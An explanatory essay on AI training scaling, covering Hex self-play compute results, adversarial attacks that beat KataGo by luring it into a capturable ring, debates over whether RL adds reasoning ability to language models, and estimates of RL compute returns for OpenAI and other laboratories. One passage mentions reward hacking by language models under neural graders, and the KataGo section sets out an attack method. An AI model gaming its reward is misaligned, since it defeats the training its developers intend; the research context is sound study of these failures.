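Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks to play Hex on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. He saved 2,800 versions during training and had them play about 700 million games. The program MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, so it also provides an absolute standard, which Jones's best networks matched.

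Between random and perfect play, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo points, the logarithmic pattern described earlier. Every 400 Elo points multiply the odds of winning by ten, so 500 points multiply them by about 18. If compute grew exponentially, the Elo rating would therefore rise linearly and the odds of beating a fixed opponent would rise exponentially, until the program played perfectly.

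Jones also gives a simpler rule of thumb: a player with twice its opponent's training compute wins about two-thirds of the time. He notes that the odds would be the same if each player drew one random number per unit of compute and the highest number won. He found no sudden jumps that might indicate a key insight, but cautions that this could be peculiar to Hex. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that Neumann and Gros found similar scaling in the board games Connect Four and Pentago.

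Each one-step increase in the game's board size, such as from 8×8 to 9×9, multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven, so going from 3×3 to 9×9 took about 118,000 times as much. Results from small boards accurately forecast those on larger ones, which makes self-play easy to plan for. But compute must grow exponentially for board size to increase steadily.

Jones also found that a player with ten times as much training could reach the same strength with about one-fifteenth of the search. For example, a player that examines 150 positions per move could be matched by one that examines only 10 but has had ten times the training. Extra search uses less compute over a few games, because it is needed only for the moves played. But over many games, extra training uses less, because it improves play in all of them. Toby Ord later applied Jones's estimate of this trade-off to language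 models.

### The attacks on KataGo

A player trained only against itself can have weaknesses that it never learns to exploit. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues looked for such weaknesses in KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an adversary solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, using about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. The adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo playing at a superhuman level, but lost to human amateurs.

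The adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. More search helped KataGo surprisingly little. The adversary still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

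People can use the same trick. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The researcher even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost certainly win.

These results also show a limitation of Elo ratings, which assume that a player who beats a strong opponent will beat weaker ones too. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary. A program's rating can keep rising in games against similar programs while a weakness like KataGo's goes unnoticed.

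KataGo is probably vulnerable to the attack because it seldom faced it in training, where its opponent was a copy of itself that hadn't learned to carry it out. Faulty scoring can't be the cause, because the rules score Go games correctly. Self-play is efficient because the opponent matches the learner's strength, but such an opponent also has the learner's weaknesses.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where the ring attack was under way. The original adversary eventually won none of 50 games against a newer version. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against that version when KataGo used enough search to play at a superhuman level.

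Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly. They evaluated KataGo's continued training on ring positions, put another copy of KataGo through nine rounds of attack and defence, and built a new Go program with a different type of neural network. They then trained new adversaries against each defence. The table shows how often these adversaries won when the defending program examined 65,536 positions per move.

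| Defence | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, up to May 2024 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| A transformer in place of a convolutional network | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. After the nine rounds, the program beat every earlier adversary, and one new attack that won 81% of games against moderate search won only 4% when the program searched eight times as much. But the program had learned to stop particular versions of the ring attack without learning the general idea, which people can easily teach to novices. Training on ring positions also left KataGo open to an unrelated attack that gets KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. This attack beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games at a lower, though still superhuman, level of search.

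Because the transformer failed too, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself is the problem. They suggest that playing only against an identical opponent discourages exploration, and that training against a varied population of opponents might work better. DeepMind used this approach for AlphaStar, its program for the video game StarCraft II. It could require a lot of computation in Go, since finding new attacks over the nine rounds took 18 times as much compute as learning to defend against them.

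## DeepSeek-R1-Zero: whether reinforcement learning adds ability or brings out what is there

AlphaGo Zero started from random play and learned Go entirely from its own games. A language model starts RL after training on trillions of tokens, including many worked solutions, so a higher score after RL is harder to interpret. RL may have taught the model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or it may only have made the model use what it had already learned from text more reliably. Researchers have argued about this since DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1-Zero in January 2025.

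### Training without worked examples

Developers usually trained a base model to imitate step-by-step solutions before starting RL. DeepSeek skipped that stage. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* that human solutions might limit the model to human ways of reasoning, and that RL without those solutions might let new ways of reasoning emerge.

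DeepSeek trained the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base on problems in mathematics, programming and logic. It prompted the model only to reason first and then answer. Software rewarded a correct final answer, or code that passed its tests, and gave an equally weighted reward for using the requested format, but it did not score the reasoning itself. DeepSeek did not use a neural network as the grader because it had found that long training runs with such graders lead to reward hacking.

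DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the run lasted 10,400 steps. At each step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, and GRPO, the method described earlier, used their scores to update the model. That comes to about 5.3 million answers, slightly more than the number of games in AlphaGo Zero's three-day run.

DeepSeek tracked progress on AIME 2024, a benchmark of the 30 questions from that year's two American Invitational Mathematics Examinations, which are competitions for strong high-school students. In the version of the paper that *Nature* published in September 2025, the average accuracy of a single answer rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. Both results are far above the average human competitor's score.

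The model's answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. It began to check its work and try other approaches, and at one point in training it suddenly began using the word "wait" much more often while doing so. DeepSeek did not specifically reward any of this. But it did double the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens after step 8,200, and both accuracy and length jumped at that point. Some of the gain therefore came from letting the model use more inference compute.

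R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For DeepSeek-R1, the version meant for users, DeepSeek added examples of readable reasoning and rewards for human preferences. Training on the first small set of examples lowered the AIME score to 59.0%, and further training raised it to 79.8%.

Guo and colleagues had hoped for new ways of reasoning, but they conclude that pre-trained models already have substantial potential for complex reasoning, and that hard questions, a reliable checker and enough compute can bring it out. That leaves open how much of R1-Zero's ability the base model already had.

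### How a model can gain accuracy and lose coverage

To find out, researchers give both models many attempts at each problem and measure pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and pass@k is the average of this chance over all the problems.

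Suppose a test has four problems. The base model solves two of them fairly often and the other two rarely. RL makes it much better at the first two and somewhat better at the third, but its success rate on the fourth drops to zero.

| | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Problems A and B, chance per attempt | 40% | 90% |
| Problem C, chance per attempt | 2% | 10% |
| Problem D, chance per attempt | 2% | 0% |
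| pass@1 | 21% | 47.5% |
| pass@16 | 64% | 70% |
| pass@256 | 99.7% | 75% |

The RL-trained model scores more than twice as high as the base model with one attempt. With 256 attempts, the base model almost certainly solves all four problems, while the trained model never solves D.

Losses like this can happen even though the reward never penalizes a correct answer to D. A group of eight attempts at D contains no success 85% of the time, so it usually gives GRPO no learning signal. Thousands of updates from easier problems strengthen the methods that work on those problems. If D needs a different method, the model may stop using it.

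### The base model's lead after many attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern across mathematics, programming and problems with images. They mostly tested RL-trained models released by other groups, with between 7 and 32 billion parameters. Nearly all came from the Qwen2.5 family, and one from Llama 3.1. The RL-trained models scored higher at k = 1, but their base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its RL-trained version by about nine points at k = 128. On AIME 2024, one RL-trained model started nearly 30 points ahead of its base model, which still overtook it as k increased.

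They also ran GRPO themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested the model on others from the same collection.

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the benefit came in the first 150 steps, with little loss of coverage. Over the next 300 steps, the model gained 16 points on the problems it was trained on but only three on new ones, and its pass@256 fell by more than four points.

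Two further checks suggested that RL had added nothing new. A 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems at least once, and its RL-trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. On two AIME problems, the base model assigned the trained model's answers about the same probability as its own most typical ones. By contrast, training a small model on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning raised pass@k well above the base model's at every k. Yue and colleagues concluded that a stronger teacher can give a model new ways of reasoning, but that RL as then practiced could not.

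They attribute the contrast with AlphaGo Zero to the number of possible actions. A program that starts with random play can find good Go moves by chance, but random text almost never solves a mathematics problem. RL on language models therefore has to rely on the base model to produce sensible attempts, and text far from what the base model usually produces is likely to be nonsense and score zero.

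Some of Yue and colleagues' own results are more mixed than this conclusion suggests. When they compared models trained with six RL algorithms in a shorter run, three slightly beat the base model's pass@256 on the new problems, and all six beat it on another benchmark, MATH500. At high k, a model can also get the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of solving a given problem within 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest AIME problems and found valid reasoning for five of the six problems they could judge from the base model, and for four of six from the trained model. Guessing is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern, but it makes small differences in coverage hard to trust.

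### Whether longer or different training widens coverage

Liu, Diao and colleagues argued the opposite in *ProRL* (2025). According to the summary in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026), their position is that prolonged RL expands what a model can solve and keeps it ahead of the base model even at high k. They saw the largest gains on tasks where the base model did worst.

It makes sense that longer training would matter most on problems the base model rarely solves. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a group of 16 attempts contains a success only 1.6% of the time. A short run may never produce one, but a run that keeps returning to the problem eventually will, and each success makes the next more likely. If the base model has no chance of solving a problem, more attempts alone would not help, and progress would have to come from related problems that it can sometimes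 solve.

More training on problems a model can already sometimes solve can do harm. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that a model that gets a problem right in one of eight attempts is already almost certain to solve it within 256. Further practice on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it narrows the range of answers the model gives. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same set of problems for 20 rounds. Between the fifth round and the last, pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

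Chen and colleagues then updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, and the model's pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. GRPO would learn nothing from such groups, but a method that gives wrong answers a negative score can, because making those answers less likely makes others more likely. Ordinary training also made some problems solvable that the base model had failed 256 times, but even more problems stopped being solvable, which hid the gain.

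This considerably weakens Yue and colleagues' argument. A model whose pass@256 falls has lost more than it gained, but it may still have gained something. How much it loses depends on choices that researchers can change.

### Gains from random rewards

Other experiments show how far a score can rise without useful feedback. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several graders, including one that rewarded answers at random. The table shows the gains on MATH-500, where the model started at 49.4%.

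| What the grader rewarded | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The base model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Half of all answers, at random | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so most of this improvement must have come from something the model could already do. Shao and colleagues identified one such skill, working through problems by writing Python code, which the model often did even though it could not run the code. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time when they included code and 28.0% of the time when they did not. Under the random and other uninformative rewards, the share of answers with code rose from 65% to 90% or more.

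That habit cannot fully explain the gain from random rewards. If each kind of answer had stayed as accurate as before, using code every time would have raised the score by only 11.5 points, to 60.9%, but random rewards raised it by 21.4 points. The model must also have become more accurate in at least one kind of answer.

Shao and colleagues trace the effect to a limit in GRPO on how much an update can gain by shifting a token's probability. The limit is a fixed percentage of the token's current probability. If it is 20%, an update gains nothing more by raising a 10% token past 12%, while a 90% token would reach its limit only at 108%, which is impossible. With random rewards, increases and decreases should cancel out, but the limit restricts rare tokens more than common ones, so the model shifts toward what it already does most.

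A rival explanation for the gains is that the models had memorised test questions. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked for the rest. According to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced 54.6% of the problems and Llama-3.1-8B only 3.8%. The review also reports that only correct rewards gave stable gains on a clean benchmark. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also links the gains to memorised answers and traces these to particular layers of the network. A third group of researchers thinks that the safeguard's effect is too small to matter and that strong models of any family can benefit. *Checking the Checkers* considers the question open.

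The effect was mostly confined to Qwen. Random or wrong rewards left Llama and OLMo models about where they started or made them worse. Even for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, correct rewards worked clearly better on AIME 2025, whose questions were written after the model's training data cutoff. The other rewards changed its score there by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

These results also affect the pass@k dispute, because most of Yue and colleagues' models belong to the same Qwen2.5 family. If a base model has memorised some of the test questions, repeated attempts give it more chances to recall the answers, so its coverage overstates its reasoning ability. Memorisation is less of a concern for their programming results, because one of the benchmarks used problems published between August 2024 and January 2025.

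*Spurious Rewards* shows that a large gain on a familiar benchmark is weak evidence of new ability. It is not direct evidence about R1-Zero, which was trained from a different base model with correct rewards. In the version for the 2026 ICML conference, Shao and colleagues recommend that researchers test their methods on several model families and use random rewards as a control.

### Coverage in the 2026 experiments

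In October 2026, Cheng, Huang and colleagues tested both sides' claims in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, using newer models and up to 1,024 attempts per problem. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base once on 48,000 mathematics problems and once on the same set plus 5,000 programming problems.

| Benchmark | pass@1, base | pass@1, maths RL | pass@1024, base | pass@1024, maths RL | pass@1024, maths and code RL |
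|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 73.0% | 87.1% | 97.8% | 96.6% | 95.8% |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 15.7% | 33.5% | 90.0% | 83.3% | 86.7% |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 12.0% | 24.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% | 90.0% |
| CodeContests (programming) | 19.7% | 25.8% | 63.1% | 63.7% | 60.5% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 36.7% | 46.0% | 100.0% | 97.5% | 98.5% |
| BoxNet (puzzles) | 3.8% | 9.9% | 34.0% | 51.0% | 67.0% |

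Single-attempt accuracy rose on every test, but coverage rose on some and fell on others. Coverage increased most clearly on BoxNet, where the base model rarely succeeded, which fits the claim in *ProRL*. Google's Gemma-3-12B, trained on the same mathematics problems, also nearly doubled its BoxNet coverage, from 16% to 30%, even though its single-attempt accuracy there fell.

Several of the smaller differences mean little. GPQA-Diamond is a multiple-choice test with four options, so 16 random guesses would include the right answer 99% of the time, and a model can lose coverage just by no longer varying its answer between attempts. After training on mathematics alone, the model solved two fewer AIME problems from 2024 and two more from 2025, but Cheng and colleagues found neither change statistically significant.

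Individual programming problems give stronger evidence. The base model solved one problem in 375 of 1,024 attempts, and at least one of its successful programs sorted the numbers first. After training on mathematics and code, the model failed all 1,024 attempts because every program it wrote was too slow. On another problem, about switching on lamps, the base model never succeeded, while the trained model succeeded 74 times. The base model's success rate on that problem was probably below 0.29%, since it failed 1,024 times in a row, so RL probably made success at least 25 times as likely. Over the whole benchmark, the trained model solved 12 problems that the base model had not, but failed 22 that the base model had solved.

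Such a jump still doesn't prove that RL created a new method. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that RL can widen or narrow coverage just by changing how often a model chooses each method it already has. If the base model used the right method for the lamp problem once in 10,000 attempts, it would seem unable to solve the problem, and if RL made it use that method more often, it would seem to have gained a new ability.

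They also had another language model classify the methods used in 16 answers per problem from each model. The trained model used fewer methods per problem, an average of 2.66 compared with the base model's 3.24, but 12.7% of its answers used a method that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers. That figure overstates the novelty, because a second batch from the base model would also contain some methods missing from the first. A method that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers.

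Evidence from models' internal representations so far favours the view that RL changes how models choose answers. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) looked at how models represent errors in arithmetic reasoning and found that RL had changed the probabilities of the final outputs but not those representations.

Cheng and colleagues' base model scored 15.7% on AIME 2024, almost the same as DeepSeek's base model. Given 1,024 attempts at each problem, it solved 90% of them at least once, which is more than R1-Zero's final score of 77.9%. Even if some of those correct answers were lucky guesses, a score may be able to rise as much as R1-Zero's did without the model gaining the ability to solve any new problems.

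The main reason for caution is that these experiments were small. Cheng and colleagues' models made about 1.6 million attempts in training, and the model in Yue and colleagues' own 450-step run made fewer than half a million, compared with R1-Zero's 5.3 million. The models in these experiments were also far smaller than those that leading laboratories train. If new methods emerge only after long training on hard problems, the experiments would probably miss them.

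### Transfer to domains outside the training

A skill that RL strengthens in mathematics might also help elsewhere. Cheng and colleagues took the models they had trained only on mathematics and tested them on 14 benchmarks in other areas. Qwen improved on eight and got worse on six, while Gemma improved on four and got worse on ten.

| Benchmark | Qwen3, before and after | Gemma 3, before and after |
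|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.4% → 35.3% | 30.5% → 30.8% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3% → 66.1% | 69.3% → 65.0% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.4% → 47.3% | 38.1% → 35.9% |
| ToolUse (calling software tools) | 30.9% → 22.7% | 43.3% → 52.6% |
| CoQA (questions about a text) | 11.8% → 53.6% | 52.3% → 78.6% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2% → 59.6% | 69.3% → 68.1% |

Training on the same problems moved the two models' scores in opposite directions on planning, science and tool use. This may be because Qwen3-14B-Base was a base model, while Gemma had already learned to follow instructions and had less to gain. Qwen's score of 11.8% on CoQA, for example, probably had more to do with how it phrased its answers than whether it understood the text.

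Some of the losses also come from the form of the answers. In one tool-use task, Qwen made the single correct request before RL and stopped. After RL, it made the same request, then invented further exchanges with the tool and repeated the call, so the grader marked it wrong. Long, self-checking answers help in a mathematics competition, but not when the output has to be a single line that a program can read.

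RL still did less damage than imitation. When Cheng and colleagues trained Gemma on written solutions from a larger Qwen model, its scores fell on all 14 benchmarks, and its LiveCodeBench score dropped from 30.5% to 8.9%. They suggest that RL strengthens any method that works, which keeps the model closer to its original behavior, while imitation strengthens only the methods in the examples.

### Consequences for lasting growth

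If RL only brings out what a base model can already do, each base model limits what RL can achieve. Progress would then speed up while laboratories adopted RL, and afterwards would again depend on pre-training better base models. Current models may still be some way below that limit. After 150 steps of RL, Yue and colleagues' model solved 25% of new problems on the first attempt, while its base model could solve 69% within 256 attempts.

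Greater reliability can also matter a lot in long tasks. Suppose a task is a chain of steps and any mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time has an even chance of completing about seven steps. At 99%, it has the same chance of completing about 69, and at 99.9%, about 690. Real agents can often correct their mistakes, so these numbers are only illustrative, but RL could multiply a model's time horizon this way without teaching it any new methods. The horizon would keep growing exponentially only while training kept cutting the error rate by the same factor in each period.

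If RL can add abilities, it can raise the limit on what a model can do. Once a model can solve a problem occasionally, that problem becomes useful for training, and practice on it may bring harder ones within reach. This growth depends on coverage, the range of problems the model can solve in at least some attempts. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) notes that repeated attempts and search help most on rarely solved problems, so a model that loses the ability to solve them becomes less useful as an agent even if its first answers improve. Training only for first-attempt accuracy may therefore remove the occasional successes that the next round of RL needs.

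The evidence so far suggests that reinforcement learning mostly helps models make better use of methods they already have, though it has also increased coverage on tasks where the base model was weak. Laboratories can carry these gains forward by training a new model on the previous model's successful answers, as DeepSeek did when it used R1's reasoning to train smaller models. The uneven transfer between domains is harder to overcome. Each field may need its own problems and graders, and training in one can undo progress in another, so broad exponential growth would also require a growing supply of training environments.

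## OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-5: what each tenfold increase in training bought

Even with enough training environments, a laboratory has to pay for the attempts its models make in them. The best public evidence of how much that spending improves the models is a pair of charts in OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which introduced o1 that September. o1 was OpenAI's first reasoning model, trained with RL to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering.

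Both charts show how often o1 solved AIME competition problems with a single attempt. In one, accuracy rises with the compute spent on RL, and in the other with the compute o1 spends thinking about each problem. The points lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic compute axis, so each tenfold increase in compute raised accuracy by roughly the same number of percentage points. The finished model averaged 74% on the 2024 exams, while GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without this training, averaged 12%.

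### An exchange rate between training and thinking

The two lines have different slopes. Toby Ord's October 2025 essay *How Well Does RL Scale?* uses the difference to work out how much extra thinking gives the same improvement as a given amount of extra training. Each chart covers almost exactly a hundredfold increase in compute, or two tenfold steps.

| | Accuracy over a hundredfold increase | Points per tenfold step | Increase needed to go from 20% to 80% |
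|---|---|---|---|
| Inference compute | about 20% to 80% | 30 | 100 times |
| RL compute | about 33% to 66% | about 16 | about 10,000 times |

Both lines show the logarithmic returns described earlier, but RL needs roughly twice as many tenfold steps for the same gain, four instead of two. Doubling the number of tenfold steps means squaring the increase, so the rule can be written as

equivalent increase in inference = √(increase in RL compute)

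Ten times as much RL raises scores about as much as three times as much thinking, and 10,000 times as much RL raises them as much as 100 times as much thinking. The 10,000 is rounded. If two tenfold increases in RL compute add 33 points, a 60-point gain takes 3.6 such increases, or about 4,300 times the compute.

Ord has more evidence for the inference slope than for the RL slope. With more inference compute, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 improved at almost the same rate on an AIME benchmark, and so did several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. For other models and benchmarks, scores level off before 80% or have a different slope, often a worse one. These figures also leave out most of what a developer can gain by sampling many answers. When OpenAI sampled 1,000 answers per problem and chose among them with a learned scoring function, o1's AIME score rose from 74% to 93%.

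The RL slope comes from OpenAI alone, but a second OpenAI chart supports it. OpenAI (2025) reported that its next reasoning model, o3, used ten times as much RL training compute as o1. The launch video showed both models' accuracy on another version of AIME during training, with o1 covering three tenfold increases in compute and o3 a fourth. Over the four increases, accuracy rose from about 26% to 88%, or 15.5 points per tenfold increase, very close to the slope in the o1 chart.

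The square-root rule also predicts that o3 should match o1's scores with about a third of the tokens, and OpenAI's charts show roughly that. Ord found the same threefold reduction between o3 and GPT-5 on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions. This is weaker support for the rule, because Ord infers from the reduction that GPT-5 had ten times o3's RL compute. The comparison therefore can't also confirm how much a tenfold increase reduces token use.

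OpenAI's own figures for the reduction in output tokens from o3 to GPT-5 vary widely. *Introducing GPT-5* reports better results than o3 with 50–80% fewer output tokens, a two- to fivefold reduction. *Introducing GPT-5 for developers* reports only 22% fewer on SWE-bench Verified at high reasoning effort. But GPT-5 also scored higher there, 74.9% to o3's 69.1%, so the reduction at an equal score would have been larger.

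### Paying once or paying for every answer

Training is a one-off expense, but a developer pays for inference every time someone uses the model, so it matters how much of the gain from RL depends on longer answers. Ord compared the reasoning model Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 3.6, which was probably close to the model Anthropic started from. At the same answer length, Sonnet 3.7 scored only slightly higher. Most of its advantage came from using about 30 times as many tokens, which the older model could not do productively.

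A developer in this position might spend 1% more on training and 30 times as much on each answer. Ord thinks RL's main effect on language models may be to make long reasoning worthwhile. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) disputes several of Ord's conclusions but accepts this one, and adds that harder tasks often take more steps.

Epoch AI also points out that RL lets models do tasks that earlier models could not do with any amount of inference, including many in METR's set. The exchange rate leaves out this gain, and the o1 charts can't measure it because they cover an exam on which both more training and more thinking helped. If RL extends the range of tasks where thinking longer helps, it is worth more than the square-root rule implies. In the experiments on DeepSeek-style training described above, RL extended that range on some benchmarks and narrowed it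 on others.

### The chain to a millionfold

To compare RL with the era of pre-training, Ord asks how much RL would produce a gain as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The estimate has three steps:

1. Each jump from one numbered GPT model to the next, up to GPT-4, took about 100 times more pre-training compute.
2. A hundredfold increase in training is worth about a thousandfold increase in inference, according to Ord's reading of Jones's work on board games and a 2023 analysis by Epoch AI.
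3. RL needs twice as many tenfold steps as inference, so the thousandfold increase becomes a millionfold one.

Ord presents the result as an educated guess. It is very sensitive to the second step, because the third step squares its result. In Jones's experiments with Hex, ten times the training replaced about 15 times the search, so a hundred times the training would replace about 225 times the search (15 × 15), instead of Ord's 1,000. Squaring 225 gives about 50,000, which is still an enormous increase for one generation of progress but a twentieth of Ord's figure.

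### Nearly free until RL rivals pre-training

Ord attributes the rapid early gains from RL to its very small starting budget, as does the essay on METR's time horizons. The table sets pre-training compute to 1 and shows how each tenfold increase in RL compute changes the total.

| RL compute | Total training compute | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
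| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

Under the square-root rule, every row gives the same threefold saving in tokens. Ord uses the second row to illustrate the step from o1 to o3, which would have increased training compute by about a tenth. Ord estimates that by late 2025, laboratories had increased RL about a millionfold while at most doubling their total training costs. Another millionfold increase in RL would multiply those total costs by nearly a million.

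xAI appeared to have reached the middle row already. According to Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, xAI said that Grok 4 used ten times as much RL compute as Grok 3. A chart in the July 2025 launch video suggested that this brought RL compute level with pre-training compute.

Epoch AI's *Grok 4 training resources* estimates that training the model took 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips and cost $490 million. The estimate relies on assumptions about how much xAI scaled up from Grok 3. If half of that training was RL, a tenfold increase in RL would bring the total to about 1.35 billion hours and about $2.7 billion at the same prices. The next tenfold increase would bring it to about 12.4 billion hours and about $25 billion.

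Cursor, which makes programming software, says in *Introducing Composer 2.5* that the Colossus 2 data centre has the capacity of a million H100s. Using all of it, the first of these runs would take about eight weeks, the second about 17 months and a third about 14 years. So one more tenfold increase was practical with the hardware of 2026 and a second was barely practical, but anything beyond that needs much better chips, larger data centres or more efficient training.

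This fits Ord's forecast. In his October essay, he expected perhaps one more tenfold increase beyond GPT-5 before cheap RL scaling ended. In the longer November version, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he changed this to "another jump or two" from scaling RL by 10 or 100 times.

An expensive tenfold increase in training can still be worthwhile if it makes the model cheaper to run. If the model reaches the same accuracy with a third of the tokens, answering costs two-thirds less. In the table's units, going from 0.01 to 0.1 costs 0.09, which is recovered once the answers would otherwise have cost 0.135. Going from 1 to 10 costs 9, which is recovered at 13.5, nearly seven times the previous total training budget. According to Ord, leading developers already spend more on running their models than on training them. For a sufficiently popular model, even the step from 1 to 10 could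 make financial sense.

### The budgets that are known

Most laboratories had probably not caught up with xAI by the end of 2025. DeepSeek has published the clearest figures. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2,664,000 GPU-hours for pre-training and 5,000 for post-training, which includes RL and all other training after pre-training. A year later, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reported a post-training budget above 10% of the pre-training cost and performance comparable to GPT-5's. DeepSeek argued that open models had been falling behind on hard tasks partly because their developers spent too little on post-training.

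In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, a report for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Kourabi and Patel (2026) gave outside estimates for other companies. They estimated that the Chinese laboratory behind the Qwen models used about 5% as much compute for post-training as for pre-training. They thought the share for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was probably under 5% at launch. They believed Google had increased the share for Gemini 3 but still spent little on post-training compared with its rivals.

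| Model | Spending after pre-training | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 0.2% of pre-training | DeepSeek |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | under 5% of pre-training | estimate by Kourabi and Patel |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | about equal to pre-training (RL only) | Ord's reading of xAI's chart |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, December 2025 | over 10% of pre-training | DeepSeek |
| Qwen, January 2026 | about 5% of pre-training | estimate by Kourabi and Patel |
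| Composer 2.5, May 2026 | 85% of all compute | Cursor |

The last row shows how large a share of compute can go to additional training when another company has paid for the base model. Cursor built Composer 2.5, a programming model, on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. If the 85% is a share of all the compute used to train the model, including Moonshot's, Cursor's additional training used nearly six times as much compute as the base model's training. Cursor's share included further pre-training as well as RL, and the company does not say how it divided the compute between them.

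The figures are only roughly comparable. DeepSeek-V3's 5,000 hours exclude the RL that produced DeepSeek-R1, although V3 learned from R1's reasoning. Some figures may count chip-hours and others arithmetic operations, and chips do less arithmetic per hour when they generate text than in pre-training. Still, a laboratory at 10% could increase its RL tenfold without quite doubling its total training compute. At the end of 2025, much of the industry had room for at least one such increase before reaching the point where, by Ord's arithmetic, further increases in RL would raise total compute steeply.

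### One bit per attempt

Ord connects the poor returns to the limit of one bit of information per pass-or-fail grade. Ord's essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative adds that a grade carries the full bit only when the model succeeds half the time. For a success rate p, the information in bits is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This gives 1 bit at a 50% success rate, 0.47 at 90% and 0.08 at 99%. Training a model to be highly reliable therefore takes an especially large amount of compute, since most attempts only show that it can already do the task. Many practical uses need success rates above 99%.

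A commenter on Ord's work pointed out that a low information rate does not by itself explain the slope in the o1 chart. If each unit of RL compute taught a model a ten-thousandth as much as a unit of pre-training compute throughout training, the RL curve would lie further to the right on a logarithmic axis but rise just as steeply. For the slope to be lower, the model has to learn less and less per unit of compute as training continues.

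Growing answers would have that effect. R1-Zero's answers, for instance, lengthened from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training. If the length of an attempt grows in proportion to the number of training steps n, the total compute C grows with n². A hundred times more compute then buys only ten times more steps. If accuracy rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, then

log n = ½ log C + constant

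and the slope is half what it would be with answers of fixed length. That could account for a good part of the inefficiency, though not all of it. In Ord's chain, RL needs six tenfold steps to match two of pre-training, which is three times as many rather than twice. The explanation also assumes that length grows steadily throughout, and OpenAI has not shown whether o1's did.

It does suggest that giving the model more feedback per attempt would help. Cursor reports that attempts in its training can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. If the model calls a nonexistent tool but recovers and finishes the task, that one error among hundreds of tool calls barely changes the final reward.

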